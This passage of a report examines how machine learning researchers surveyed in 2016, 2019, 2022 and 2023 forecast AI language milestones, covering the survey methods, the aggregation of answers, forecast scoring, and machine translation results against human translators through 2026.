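# AI researchers' forecasts of language milestones since 2016, and when machines reached them

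## How AI researchers were asked to date future abilities

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which machine learning researchers estimate when AI will be able to do things such as fold laundry, write a school history essay or do every human job. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and kept the questions nearly the same each time. Many of the dates the researchers gave have now passed, and the surveys are one of the few systematic records of what the field expected of language models.

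Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the 2016 answers against events and found that the experts "did a fairly good job". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls the researchers' past estimates "too pessimistic". In the 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged that the 2016 panel got things about right, but that the 2022 panel, answering the same questions, gave dates that were years too late, in some cases for tasks that machines could already do. The blog Planned Obsolescence also rated the 2016 panel as reasonably well calibrated, but used the 2022 answers and results from forecasting contests to argue that language models had surprised most experts.

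This partly reflects a real difference between the two panels and partly comes from how AI Impacts asked the questions and turned the answers into dates. For the school essay alone, either 2023 or 2026 is a fair summary of the forecast in the 2016 survey.

### Who answered

For the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at the same two conferences. In 2023, it added three more conferences and a journal, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports.

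| Survey | Dates | Where the invited authors had published | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | NIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |

The response rates are ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of around 10% for mailing lists as long as the one in 2023. The organisers paid people to take part and kept the invitation vague so that strong opinions about AI would not determine who replied. They found mostly small differences between people who replied and people who did not. One exception was that in 2023 researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the general rate, according to Grace (2025)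 in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. That group expects human-level AI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates for it.

The respondents' limited expertise is a bigger worry than who they were. They had written AI papers, but few specialized in any given task, and none were chosen for skill at forecasting. The opening page of AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives a median completion time of 12 minutes and asks for "current best guesses". Alexander counts only 45 repeat respondents among about 740 in 2022, so a date that moved between 2016 and 2022 mostly reflects different researchers answering, rather than the same people changing their minds.

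Each respondent saw only four tasks, which the software picked at random from a list of 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Random selection keeps the answers to each task unbiased, but the groups were small in 2016, when some tasks had as few as 24 respondents. The organisers split those people between two versions of the question, so a 2016 median can come from about a dozen guesses. In 2023 each task had around 250 respondents.

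Besides these three surveys, Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019. They reworded many of the questions, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against direct comparison. Grace also ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024 and in October 2025 still described its results as "coming soon".

### What "feasible" means

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts asked researchers when each task, or milestone, would be feasible. It defined a task as feasible once at least one of the labs with the most money and staff could build a system to do it in under a year. It told respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to build one.

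This shifts every date. Suppose that in June 2023 a lab first shows a system that meets a milestone. If the lab built it within the preceding year, the task may have been feasible as early as June 2022, and a forecaster who named the summer of 2022 may have been right. It may have been feasible even earlier if no lab with the means had tried. A public demonstration therefore fixes only the latest possible date. Levermore's scoring in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, allowed a year for this by covering only what the experts had expected within five and a half years.

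The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence about whether a milestone has been reached than a demonstration is. A lab may have a system that can do the task but not have announced it, or may never have tried, so Levermore thought the count of achieved milestones was probably too low.

Someone also has to decide whether a given system meets the description, a decision forecasters call a resolution. The phone banking task, for example, requires a machine to serve a bank's customers as well as human operators do, including with one-off requests, without annoying customers more than the operators do. No standard test measures that annoyance. Two careful judges can put the resolution of a task like this in different years, so it is often more accurate to give a range of years.

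### Two ways of asking for a date

Half of the respondents were asked in how many years a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half were asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing).

In principle, the choice of framing should not matter, because a person with settled beliefs about a task has, in effect, a single curve in mind that shows probability rising over the years. Respondents given the first framing name the years that match three fixed probabilities, while those given the second name the probabilities for three fixed years.

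Respondents do not answer as if they had such a curve. In 2016, AI Impacts asked half of its panel how long it would take to reach an even chance of human-level AI, and the median answer was 40 years. The other half, asked for the chance of human-level AI within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. The gap remained in 2023, when the group given fixed years put the even chance 34 years away and the group given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

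The effect is less consistent for narrower tasks. Levermore compared the two framings on ten of the 2016 tasks. Asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for five, no difference for three and earlier forecasts for two. It is unclear which framing to trust more. Grace and colleagues found no firm guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the two.

The fixed-years framing has a further limitation for abilities that arrived quickly. The 2016 respondents given this framing answered no questions about years before 2026, so the published curves for that group in 2019 or 2023 come from curve-fitting.

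### From three answers to one curve

To combine everyone's answers, the organisers first turned each person's three points into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set how soon and how steeply. If a respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve F is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

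(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

They then averaged the heights of all n curves, year by year:

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The result, A, is the aggregate forecast. When a survey paper's abstract gives a single year for a milestone, that is the year A passes 50%.

The median answer for a task is the middle value among the years that fixed-probabilities respondents gave for an even chance of machines being able to do it. It doesn't use fitted curves or any answers from the fixed-years group.

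The median answer and the aggregate forecast can differ by years. Suppose five people give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 6, 7, 50 and 50 years. The median answer is 7 years. But for year 7 they might put the probability at about 70%, 60%, 50%, 0% and 0%, which average to 36%, so the aggregate forecast reaches 50% only later. A few respondents with very late dates can delay it for a long time. Late answers from the fixed-years group also delay it. This is why the school essay has two dates. The median answer, which Alexander uses, is 2023, and the aggregate forecast, given in the 2018 paper's abstract, is 2026. With either measure, if a panel is well calibrated, about half of its milestones should arrive before their 50% dates and half after.

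*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined flaws in the curve fitting, using the 2023 data. The gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so its curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not three, and respondents never saw the curves the organisers fitted to their answers. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such distortions matter little when hundreds of curves are averaged. Replacing the gamma distribution with a more flexible family that matched all three points barely changed the aggregate. Using the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it considerably more. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

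The narrow band around the aggregate curve in the published charts shows how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion, but it can be misread as showing how much respondents agreed. Their answers in fact varied widely. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the chance of human-level AI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

### The larger events behind the milestones

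So far, this report has used "human-level AI" for two more exact terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The questions about both terms exclude work in which being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and concern what is possible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The two definitions are nearly the same, but respondents have always dated FAOL decades later than HLMI.

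Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed is disputed. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports significant disagreement among experts over how much progress would speed up once AI could automate AI research. People who expect a fast takeoff usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The ESPAI question about an intelligence explosion describes this loop as making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

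Nobody can score forecasts of these events yet, but Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the narrower milestones that experts expected within a decade would eventually provide evidence about how reliable those experts are.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure for probability forecasts. It is the average, over all events, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

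Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a machine will win a certain quiz by the end of the year, and a 30% chance that one will win a certain poetry prize. A machine wins the quiz, but none wins the prize. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the forecaster's score is their average, 0.065. If a machine had won the prize but not the quiz, the squared gaps would have been 0.64 and 0.49, and the score 0.565. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Random guessing scores worse, at about 0.33 according to Levermore.

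A Brier score requires a deadline and does not measure how far off a forecast was in time. A task that machines manage a month after the deadline counts the same as one they never manage. Measuring how many years too early or too late the experts were requires comparing the forecast date with the date of resolution. For milestones that have not yet been resolved, we know only that this date is after today.

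Leaving out tasks that machines have not yet done would skew the result. Suppose that researchers gave each of two tasks an even chance of being done by the end of 2024. Machines do the first at the end of 2022 and have still not done the second at the end of 2026. The forecast for the first was two years too late, and the forecast for the second was at least two years too early. If only the finished task is counted, the researchers look too pessimistic by two years. Including the unfinished task with its minimum error of two years brings the average error to zero. If machines don't do the second task until the end of 2036, the researchers will have been too optimistic by five years on average.

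## What researchers expected in 2016 and 2019

In mid-2016, computers were good at finding facts in text but did badly on questions that required understanding. In a contest that ended that February, teams wrote programs to answer multiple-choice science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. Guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 41%. The best of 780 teams reached 59%, and the winner estimated that search alone could have earned 55% (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, 2016). In June, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a reading test in which every answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. On a measure of overlap with the right answer, the paper's program scored 51% and people scored 87%. Researchers judged language models mainly by how well they predicted the next word. A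 record-setting Google model was about as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, 2016).

Speech technology was further along. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) described a system that got 3.6% of words wrong when transcribing news articles read aloud in quiet conditions, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. On recordings from noisy places, the system got 22% wrong and people got 12% wrong. Synthetic voices were still easy to tell from real ones. Listeners rated natural American English 0.69 points above the best existing synthetic voice on a five-point scale. *WaveNet* halved that gap in September 2016, after the survey had closed.

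### Nine language tasks

The table below lists nine tasks from the 2016 survey in shortened wording. AI Impacts published the median answers for each framing, and Grace and colleagues published the aggregate forecasts in the last column. All times are measured from mid-2016.

| Task | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Aggregate: years until a 50% chance |
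|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text in most popular languages about as well as a fluent amateur | 3, 7, 15 | 50%, 65%, 94.5% | 8.0 |
| Answer easily googled factoid questions better than an expert with internet access | 3, 5, 10 | 50%, 82.5%, 99% | 7.2 |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 65%, 90% | 9.8 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 40%, 70%, 90% | 10.0 |
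| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2, 7, 15 | 25%, 50%, 90% | 9.6 |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 3, 6, 10 | 40%, 75%, 99% | 8.2 |
| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical person | 5, 10, 20 | 65%, 95%, 99% | 7.8 |
| Read a passage aloud so that an expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 90%, 99% | 9.0 |
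| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 10, 30, 50 | 1%, 25%, 62.5% | 33.0 |

The survey gave an example of each of the three kinds of question: which substance makes oleander poisonous (factoid), what it means if the lights dim when the microwave goes on (open-ended), and whether the thylacine is extinct (no definite answer).

Apart from the bestseller, every aggregate forecast falls 7 to 10 years after the survey, between 2023 and 2026. The order within that group deserves little weight, because four of the nine median answers for when a milestone would have an even chance of being reached are exactly ten years. That suggests respondents were guessing round numbers rather than carefully ranking the milestones.

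The human standard varies a lot from task to task. A translation system only has to match a bilingual person with no skill at translating, so it could pass even if professionals were still far better. A question-answering system has to beat a specialist who can look things up. The plagiarism condition stops a machine from copying an existing essay, but the question doesn't specify a length or a grader. The bestseller has to be good enough to make the list but doesn't have to sell.

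The survey also included two unusual translation tasks. The aggregate forecast was 16.6 years for translating a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts could, using a single document that also existed in English. It was 10 years for learning to translate speech in a new language from subtitled films alone.

At the 50% level, the fixed-years group gave later dates than the fixed-probabilities group for six of the nine tasks. The groups gave the same dates for open-ended questions and reading aloud, and the fixed-years group gave an earlier date for transcription. They disagreed most about phone banking. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 90% chance within ten years, while the median respondent in the fixed-years group expected a 40% chance in the same period.

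### The school essay under both framings

The framing of the question makes a large difference when scoring the forecasts for the essay milestone. Twenty people answered in the fixed-probabilities framing, and their median for a 50% chance was 7 years, or 2023. Another 22 answered in the fixed-years framing, and their medians were 25% by 2026, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2066. The published aggregate, which combines both groups, reaches 50% in 2026.

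If a machine first wrote a qualifying essay in late 2022, that was roughly in line with the 2023 median, about three years earlier than the aggregate forecast, and about thirteen years earlier than the fixed-years group's answers. If the task had been feasible for a year before anyone demonstrated it, each gap grows by a year.

The 2026 date is a compromise between people who thought the essay likely within a decade and people who thought it unlikely. It matches neither group's median answers. In the fixed-years group, the average chance for the first ten years was 36%, higher than the median of 25% because a quarter of the group gave 60% or more. For the combined curve to reach 50% at 9.6 years, the fitted curves of the fixed-probabilities group must have averaged about 65% by then.

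With groups this small, some of the difference may come from who happened to be in each. Answers in the fixed-probabilities group ranged from 1 year to 20 years, and in the fixed-years group the chance given for the first ten years ranged from 0% to 90%. Many researchers probably didn't know how widely their colleagues' views varied. When AI Impacts asked about the date of HLMI, more than half the respondents guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

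### The 2019 survey

Three years later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked a new group about many of the same tasks, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML and got 524 replies, mostly in September and October 2019. Of those who replied, 214 skipped the forecasting questions and 14 gave probabilities that fell over time or text that made no sense, which left 296 usable responses. Each person saw three tasks, so a typical task had 30 to 40 forecasts.

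Machines overtook the human score on the SQuAD reading test in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). They took only ten months to do the same on a harder version, which added questions whose answers were not in the passage.

Respondents to the 2016 survey forecast when a task would be feasible. Zhang and colleagues instead asked when someone would achieve it and make the result public, so that the forecasts would be easier to check later. This test is harder to meet, because a lab has to choose to do the task and then publish the result. If the 2019 respondents gave an earlier date for the same task than the 2016 respondents did, they were clearly more optimistic. A later date is ambiguous, since they may only have been allowing for the delay between being able to do the task and showing it.

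They also dropped all three question-answering tasks and made two of the others harder. The history essay became a 10-page essay for a college class. The bestseller now had to reach the *New York Times* list, and a short story no longer counted. These are the median answers for the six language tasks that remained:

| Task in 2019 | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 1, 5 and 10 years |
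|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2, 5, 10 | 5%, 30%, 80% |
| Phone banking | 3, 8, 12 | 5%, 40%, 90% |
| Transcription | 2, 5, 10 | 10%, 40%, 80% |
| Reading aloud | 1, 3, 10 | 15%, 68%, 95% |
| College history essay | 5, 10, 15 | 5%, 50%, 85% |
| Bestselling novel | 5, 15, 25 | 0%, 8%, 20% |

In the fixed-years answers, the chance of success within ten years rose for every task between 2016 and 2019, but this may not mean that researchers had become more optimistic. For the essay it rose from 25% to 85%, although the 2019 essay was longer and at college level. Ten years was the nearest of the three dates in the 2016 question and the furthest in the 2019 one. If people treat the range of years on offer as a hint and spread their answers across it, the ten-year figure would go up even if nobody had changed their mind.

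The essay answers fit that explanation well. In both surveys the median respondent gave a 50% chance by the middle date, which was 20 years away in 2016 and 5 years away in 2019. The gap between the framings also reversed in 2019, when the fixed-years group expected an even chance by late 2024 and the fixed-probabilities group by late 2029. The years listed in the question may therefore affect the answers as much as the framing does.

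The fixed-probabilities answers are a better guide to what changed because that question kept the same three probabilities. The median time to a 50% chance fell from 10 years to 3 for reading aloud, from 10 to 5 for transcription, from 7 to 5 for translation and from 30 to 15 for the bestseller. It rose from 6 to 8 for phone banking and from 7 to 10 for the essay. The new test might explain the rise for phone banking, and the essay task had also become harder. Each median is based on answers from 15 to 26 people.

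### Why the bestseller has two dates

The 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2049 as the 2016 forecast for a machine-written bestseller, while Zhang and colleagues give 2059. Both teams fitted gamma curves to the same 2016 answers but combined the curves differently. Zhang and colleagues also report that the forecast had moved up to 2034 by 2019.

Grace and colleagues averaged the curves' heights. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median, across all respondents, of each of the curves' two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, and drew a single curve from the two medians. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to extreme answers and because earlier research had found it more accurate for forecasting. As a check, they also published results from the older method.

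| Task | Averaged curves, 2016 and 2019 | Median shape and scale, 2016 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024.4, 2025.8 | 2024.4, 2025.5 |
| Phone banking | 2024.7, 2026.2 | 2022.4, 2025.9 |
| Transcription | 2024.3, 2025.0 | 2026.6, 2024.9 |
| Reading aloud | 2025.4, 2023.2 | 2025.8, 2024.8 |
| History essay | 2026.0, 2026.3 | 2025.3, 2026.9 |
| Bestseller | 2049.5, 2034.8 | 2058.8, 2034.1 |

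The figures are dates for a 50% chance in decimal years, so 2049.5 is the middle of 2049.

In the 2016 forecasts for the bestseller, a few optimists account for much of the difference between the averaged and median curves. Twelve people estimated the chance of a bestseller within ten years. Their median was 1%, but their average was 19% because some gave 40% or more. Those high estimates make the averaged curve rise early, reaching 25% in 2030. The average also includes people who thought the task might take a century or more, so the curve doesn't reach 75% until late 2088. The median curve is much steeper, rising from 25% in 2043 to 75% in 2079.

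Taking the medians of shape and scale separately can give a result that matches nobody's view. A gamma curve's average arrival time is its shape multiplied by its scale. If three people's curves have shapes of 1, 3 and 10 and scales of 30, 2 and 5 years, their average arrival times are 30, 6 and 50 years. The median shape is 3 and the median scale is 5 years, so the combined curve has an average of 15 years, half the median of the three people's averages.

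Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. One 2016 task was to beat professional game testers at every Atari game. The fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance was ten years, and the fixed-years group's median probability at ten years was 50%, so both groups pointed to 2026. The averaged curve passes 50% in 2025, but the curve from the medians doesn't until late 2033. For the bestseller, the fixed-probabilities median was 2046, and a straight line between the fixed-years medians reaches 50% in about 2056. The 2049 date lies between these two and the 2059 date is later than both, so 2049 better summarizes the 2016 panel's answers.

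The choice of method also affects the most quotable result of the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues reported that forecast dates for 13 of the 18 repeated tasks had moved earlier, based on curves they built from medians. With averaged curves, only 7 moved earlier, and transcription is one of the six tasks that change direction. The count of 13 is therefore weak evidence that researchers had become more optimistic across the board. The averaged curves don't show that they had become more pessimistic either, because the harder test would have pushed dates back anyway.

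Writing a bestseller is the only language task whose forecast moved a lot on every measure. The predicted date became about 15 years earlier with averaged curves and about 25 years earlier with the newer method, and the fixed-probabilities median halved, even though the definition had become stricter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arrival of transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models, may have caused this. But the evidence that opinion changed is thin. Only 27 people answered in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and if opinion had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5.5% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The changes for the other five language tasks were not close to that threshold.

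The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, and the same method applied to the 2016 answers gives 2058. But the two surveys defined HLMI differently, and the 2019 definition only required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Across 266 people and 782 forecasts, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early researchers expected the narrower milestones and how early they expected HLMI. A forecaster's record on essays or translation may therefore be of little help in judging the same person's date for HLMI.

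### The people who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 to find out whether individual researchers had changed their minds. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match with their earlier ones. This group got the original definition of HLMI, and the year by which it gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076.

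The 14-year delay in the forecast, over just over three years, wasn't statistically significant. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The direction of the change also depended on how the question was asked. Among the 27 people who gave years, the median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. The apparent pessimism came from the 22 people who gave probabilities, whose median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

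The repeat panel also had fewer researchers with first degrees from Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner. They made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not. That may be one reason the panel's dates were later than average, though it can't explain why the same people changed their forecasts.

The returning researchers mostly gave later dates for the language tasks than before. With the median method, the date for translation moved from 2023 to 2029 among ten people, the date for the essay from 2025 to late 2033 among seven, and the date for reading aloud from 2026 to 2029 among eight. The date for transcription became slightly earlier. Only one person answered the bestseller question both times, giving machines an even chance within 50 years at first and within 70 years later.

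The harder test explains some of this, but new respondents in the same year forecast the college essay for 2026, about seven years earlier than returning respondents did. It is unclear from these numbers whether people who had been in the field longer were more sceptical about essays, or whether seven people are too few to show anything.

Zhang and colleagues published their results in June 2022. By their count, labs had achieved two of the 2016 milestones by the start of that year, both of them games. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, but chance could easily explain the difference. They also wrote that several language tasks, including the school essay, factoid questions and reading aloud, might already be feasible, but that as far as they knew, nobody had tested the latest models on them.

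## Machine translation and the claims of human parity, 2016 to 2026

To meet the 2016 survey's standard, a machine had to translate only as well as an untrained bilingual, but for most types of text in most popular languages. Researchers have mostly compared machines with professional translators, usually on news and often in a single pair of languages, so neither a win nor a loss in these comparisons establishes whether a machine met that standard.

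### From single sentences to whole articles

In September 2016, three months after the survey closed, Wu, Schuster and colleagues described a new neural-network translator in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. Bilingual raters scored its output from 0 to 6 on 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. From English to Spanish it averaged 5.43, compared with 5.50 for human translations and 4.89 for Google's older system. From Chinese to English it averaged 4.26, compared with 4.64 for human translations and 3.69 for the older system. The human translators were fluent in both languages, so this was close to the comparison in the survey. But the test covered only three languages, each paired with English, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the sentences were isolated and fairly simple.

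In March 2018 a Microsoft team went further by claiming parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues). Bilingual crowd workers saw a sentence from a Chinese news story with one English translation, and scored the translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and a new set of professional translations both averaged about 69. The team defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between human and machine scores, which is easier to achieve when ratings are noisy.

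Two replies appeared within months. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the same professional translations. On single sentences, they found the machine's version more accurate 50% of the time and the human version 41% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On whole articles, they found the human version more accurate, by 52% to 37%. They also found the human version more fluent, by 51% to 32% on sentences and 50% to 22% on articles.

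Reading whole articles makes a difference because some errors are invisible in a single sentence. A system that translates each sentence separately can give the same phone app three different names, which makes the article confusing even though each sentence reads well.

The other reply, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), examined the test material. Part of the Chinese text had been translated from English, which makes it easier to translate back. When Toral and colleagues used only text first written in Chinese, they found that the machine had not reached parity.

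Both replies showed that professionals were still ahead, but the survey's milestone did not require professional quality. Hassan and colleagues had also found their system significantly better than crowdsourced translations by non-professionals, which neither reply addressed. Microsoft may therefore have met the survey's quality standard for Chinese news in 2018. The milestone also required a system to handle most texts and most popular languages, and one type of text in one direction is still far short of that.

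In *Transforming machine translation* (2020), Popel, Tomkova and colleagues reported that their English-to-Czech system preserved the meaning of news articles better than a professional agency did, though raters found the agency's text more fluent. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues hired professional translators to mark errors in entries to the 2020 edition of the yearly contest run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. These translators clearly preferred human translations into both German and English, while the contest's crowd workers had ranked some machines as high as people or higher.

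### Why graders disagreed in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Large language models like these broadened machine translation more than they raised its peak quality. A single model could translate between dozens of languages, handle many kinds of text and take in a long document at once.

Between those two releases, Levermore marked the survey's translation milestone as unmet. A commenter on the analysis marked it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT.

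The reasons for "unmet" were informal. Three bilingual friends, one of whom had taken a university course in translation, thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. The French newspaper *Le Monde* used an AI tool for its English edition but had native English-speaking journalists edit the results. One organisation still paid bilingual students with no translation training to translate between English and Chinese with AI assistance, though it may just have been slow to change. Another commenter found that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than they could, but struggled with idioms.

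None of this evidence came from a blind comparison between a machine and an untrained bilingual. People are poor judges of their own work, and a newspaper's editors are well above the survey's standard. On the other hand, a few prompts to ChatGPT can't establish much about most types of text in most popular languages. The two graders disagreed because nobody had run a blind comparison, so each had to rely on other evidence.

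The closest study to that test came later and supports the commenter, at least for GPT-4. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan et al., 2024) compared the model with translators at three levels of experience, on news, technology and biomedical texts. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and more than the other two groups. It did worse in language pairs with less training data, such as Chinese-Hindi. A junior translator is presumably better than someone with no translation skill, so GPT-4 probably met the survey's quality bar in the pairs where it did well.

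### Machines against professional agencies in 2025

In the 2024 WMT contest, human translations finished in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs, and the best systems made almost no errors translating from English into Spanish. A year later the organisers made the test harder by using a program to pick out news stories, social media threads and speech transcripts that machines were likely to translate badly.

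Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared the machines with professional translation agencies in 15 language pairs. In most pairs, raters saw several passages of a document together, highlighted each error as minor or major, and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. For speech they watched the original video. These are the average scores for ten of the pairs:

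| From English into | Professional agency | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language had its own raters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the agency in 10 of the 15 language pairs. The agency finished in the top group in only six pairs.

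Who did the rating still seems to matter. In six language pairs the raters were mainly professional translators, and they put the human translation in the top group in five. In the other nine the raters were university linguists and students or a paid bilingual crowd, and they put the human translation in the top group in one. The languages explain part of this difference, since professionals rated Icelandic and Estonian, in which machines are weaker. But Läubli and colleagues and Freitag and colleagues had found the same pattern. Individual ratings were also noisy, with an average correlation between two raters of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese on the passages that all raters scored.

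These doubts matter less for the survey's milestone than they would for a claim of professional parity. An agency should do better than an untrained bilingual, and in the widely spoken languages the best machine was ahead of the agency or a few points behind. In Korean, which was scored differently, the agency and two machines were statistically tied. The human comparison left out major languages such as Spanish and French, but machines have more text to learn from in those languages than in most others.

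### Fiction, contracts and speech

Fiction received the highest scores of any type of text in 2025. The best system scored 96.1 on fiction from English into Czech and 98.4 into Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these scores. The English source was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had too little fiction to select for difficulty. Raters who look for errors may also give high marks to a translation that is correct but has lost the author's voice.

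In a small follow-up on translations into Serbian, one researcher also tried to measure style, rereading 40 documents and marking both errors and especially natural, idiomatic passages. Such passages made up about 4% of the words in the human version and 3.5% in Gemini's. A mid-ranked system called GemTrans had the most, at 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors. Gemini was clearly better than the human translator by the researcher's overall score. These results don't show that a machine can translate a literary novel as well as a literary translator, but an untrained bilingual couldn't do that either.

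The same reasoning applies to specialised documents. Announcing a separate terminology contest, WMT (2025) said that general translation between major languages was nearly human in quality, but that translation of scientific, financial and legal texts was far from solved because it depends on using the right terms consistently. A bilingual person with no training would also get many of those terms wrong. If "most types of text" includes contracts, the machine only has to match that person's translation of a contract, which is much easier than producing a translation a lawyer would accept.

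Speech was the hardest category for machines in 2025, probably because most of them worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes.

### A human lead again in 2026

Human translators did better in the 2026 contest. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from the published ratings. Translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average rating of the 44 entries. Machine drafts that people corrected came eighth when the ratings were averaged over passages and second when they were averaged over whole documents.

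This doesn't mean machines had got worse, because the human entries covered only six of the 16 pairs. Three of those six were English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where the agencies had already won in 2025. Entries were also rated on different documents, so the overall ranking is only a rough guide.

A comparison on shared passages suggests a smaller gap, with the best machines close to the human translators. Kanojia and colleagues entered their own set of machine translations, which scored 5.7 points below the from-scratch human translations on the passages they had in common, and 5.9 points below the average of six of the strongest machines on the passages it shared with them. The passages were not the same in both cases.

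The test had also moved further from plain text. Most documents came with a video or screenshots, and raters judged the translations against these. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshots. WMT (2026) considered testing whether systems could follow a glossary, produce valid computer file formats and reproduce slang or drawn-out spellings on request. An untrained bilingual watching the video would have an advantage over a machine given only a faulty transcript, but the survey asked about translating text.

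Other work from 2026 shows how much the results depend on how translations are rated. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic grader that ranked the from-scratch human translations 13.3 on average and the human-corrected machine drafts 1.3, the best of any entry. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the ranking of eight systems changed with the rating method, and machines beat the human reference on measures of accuracy.

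### Languages with little written material

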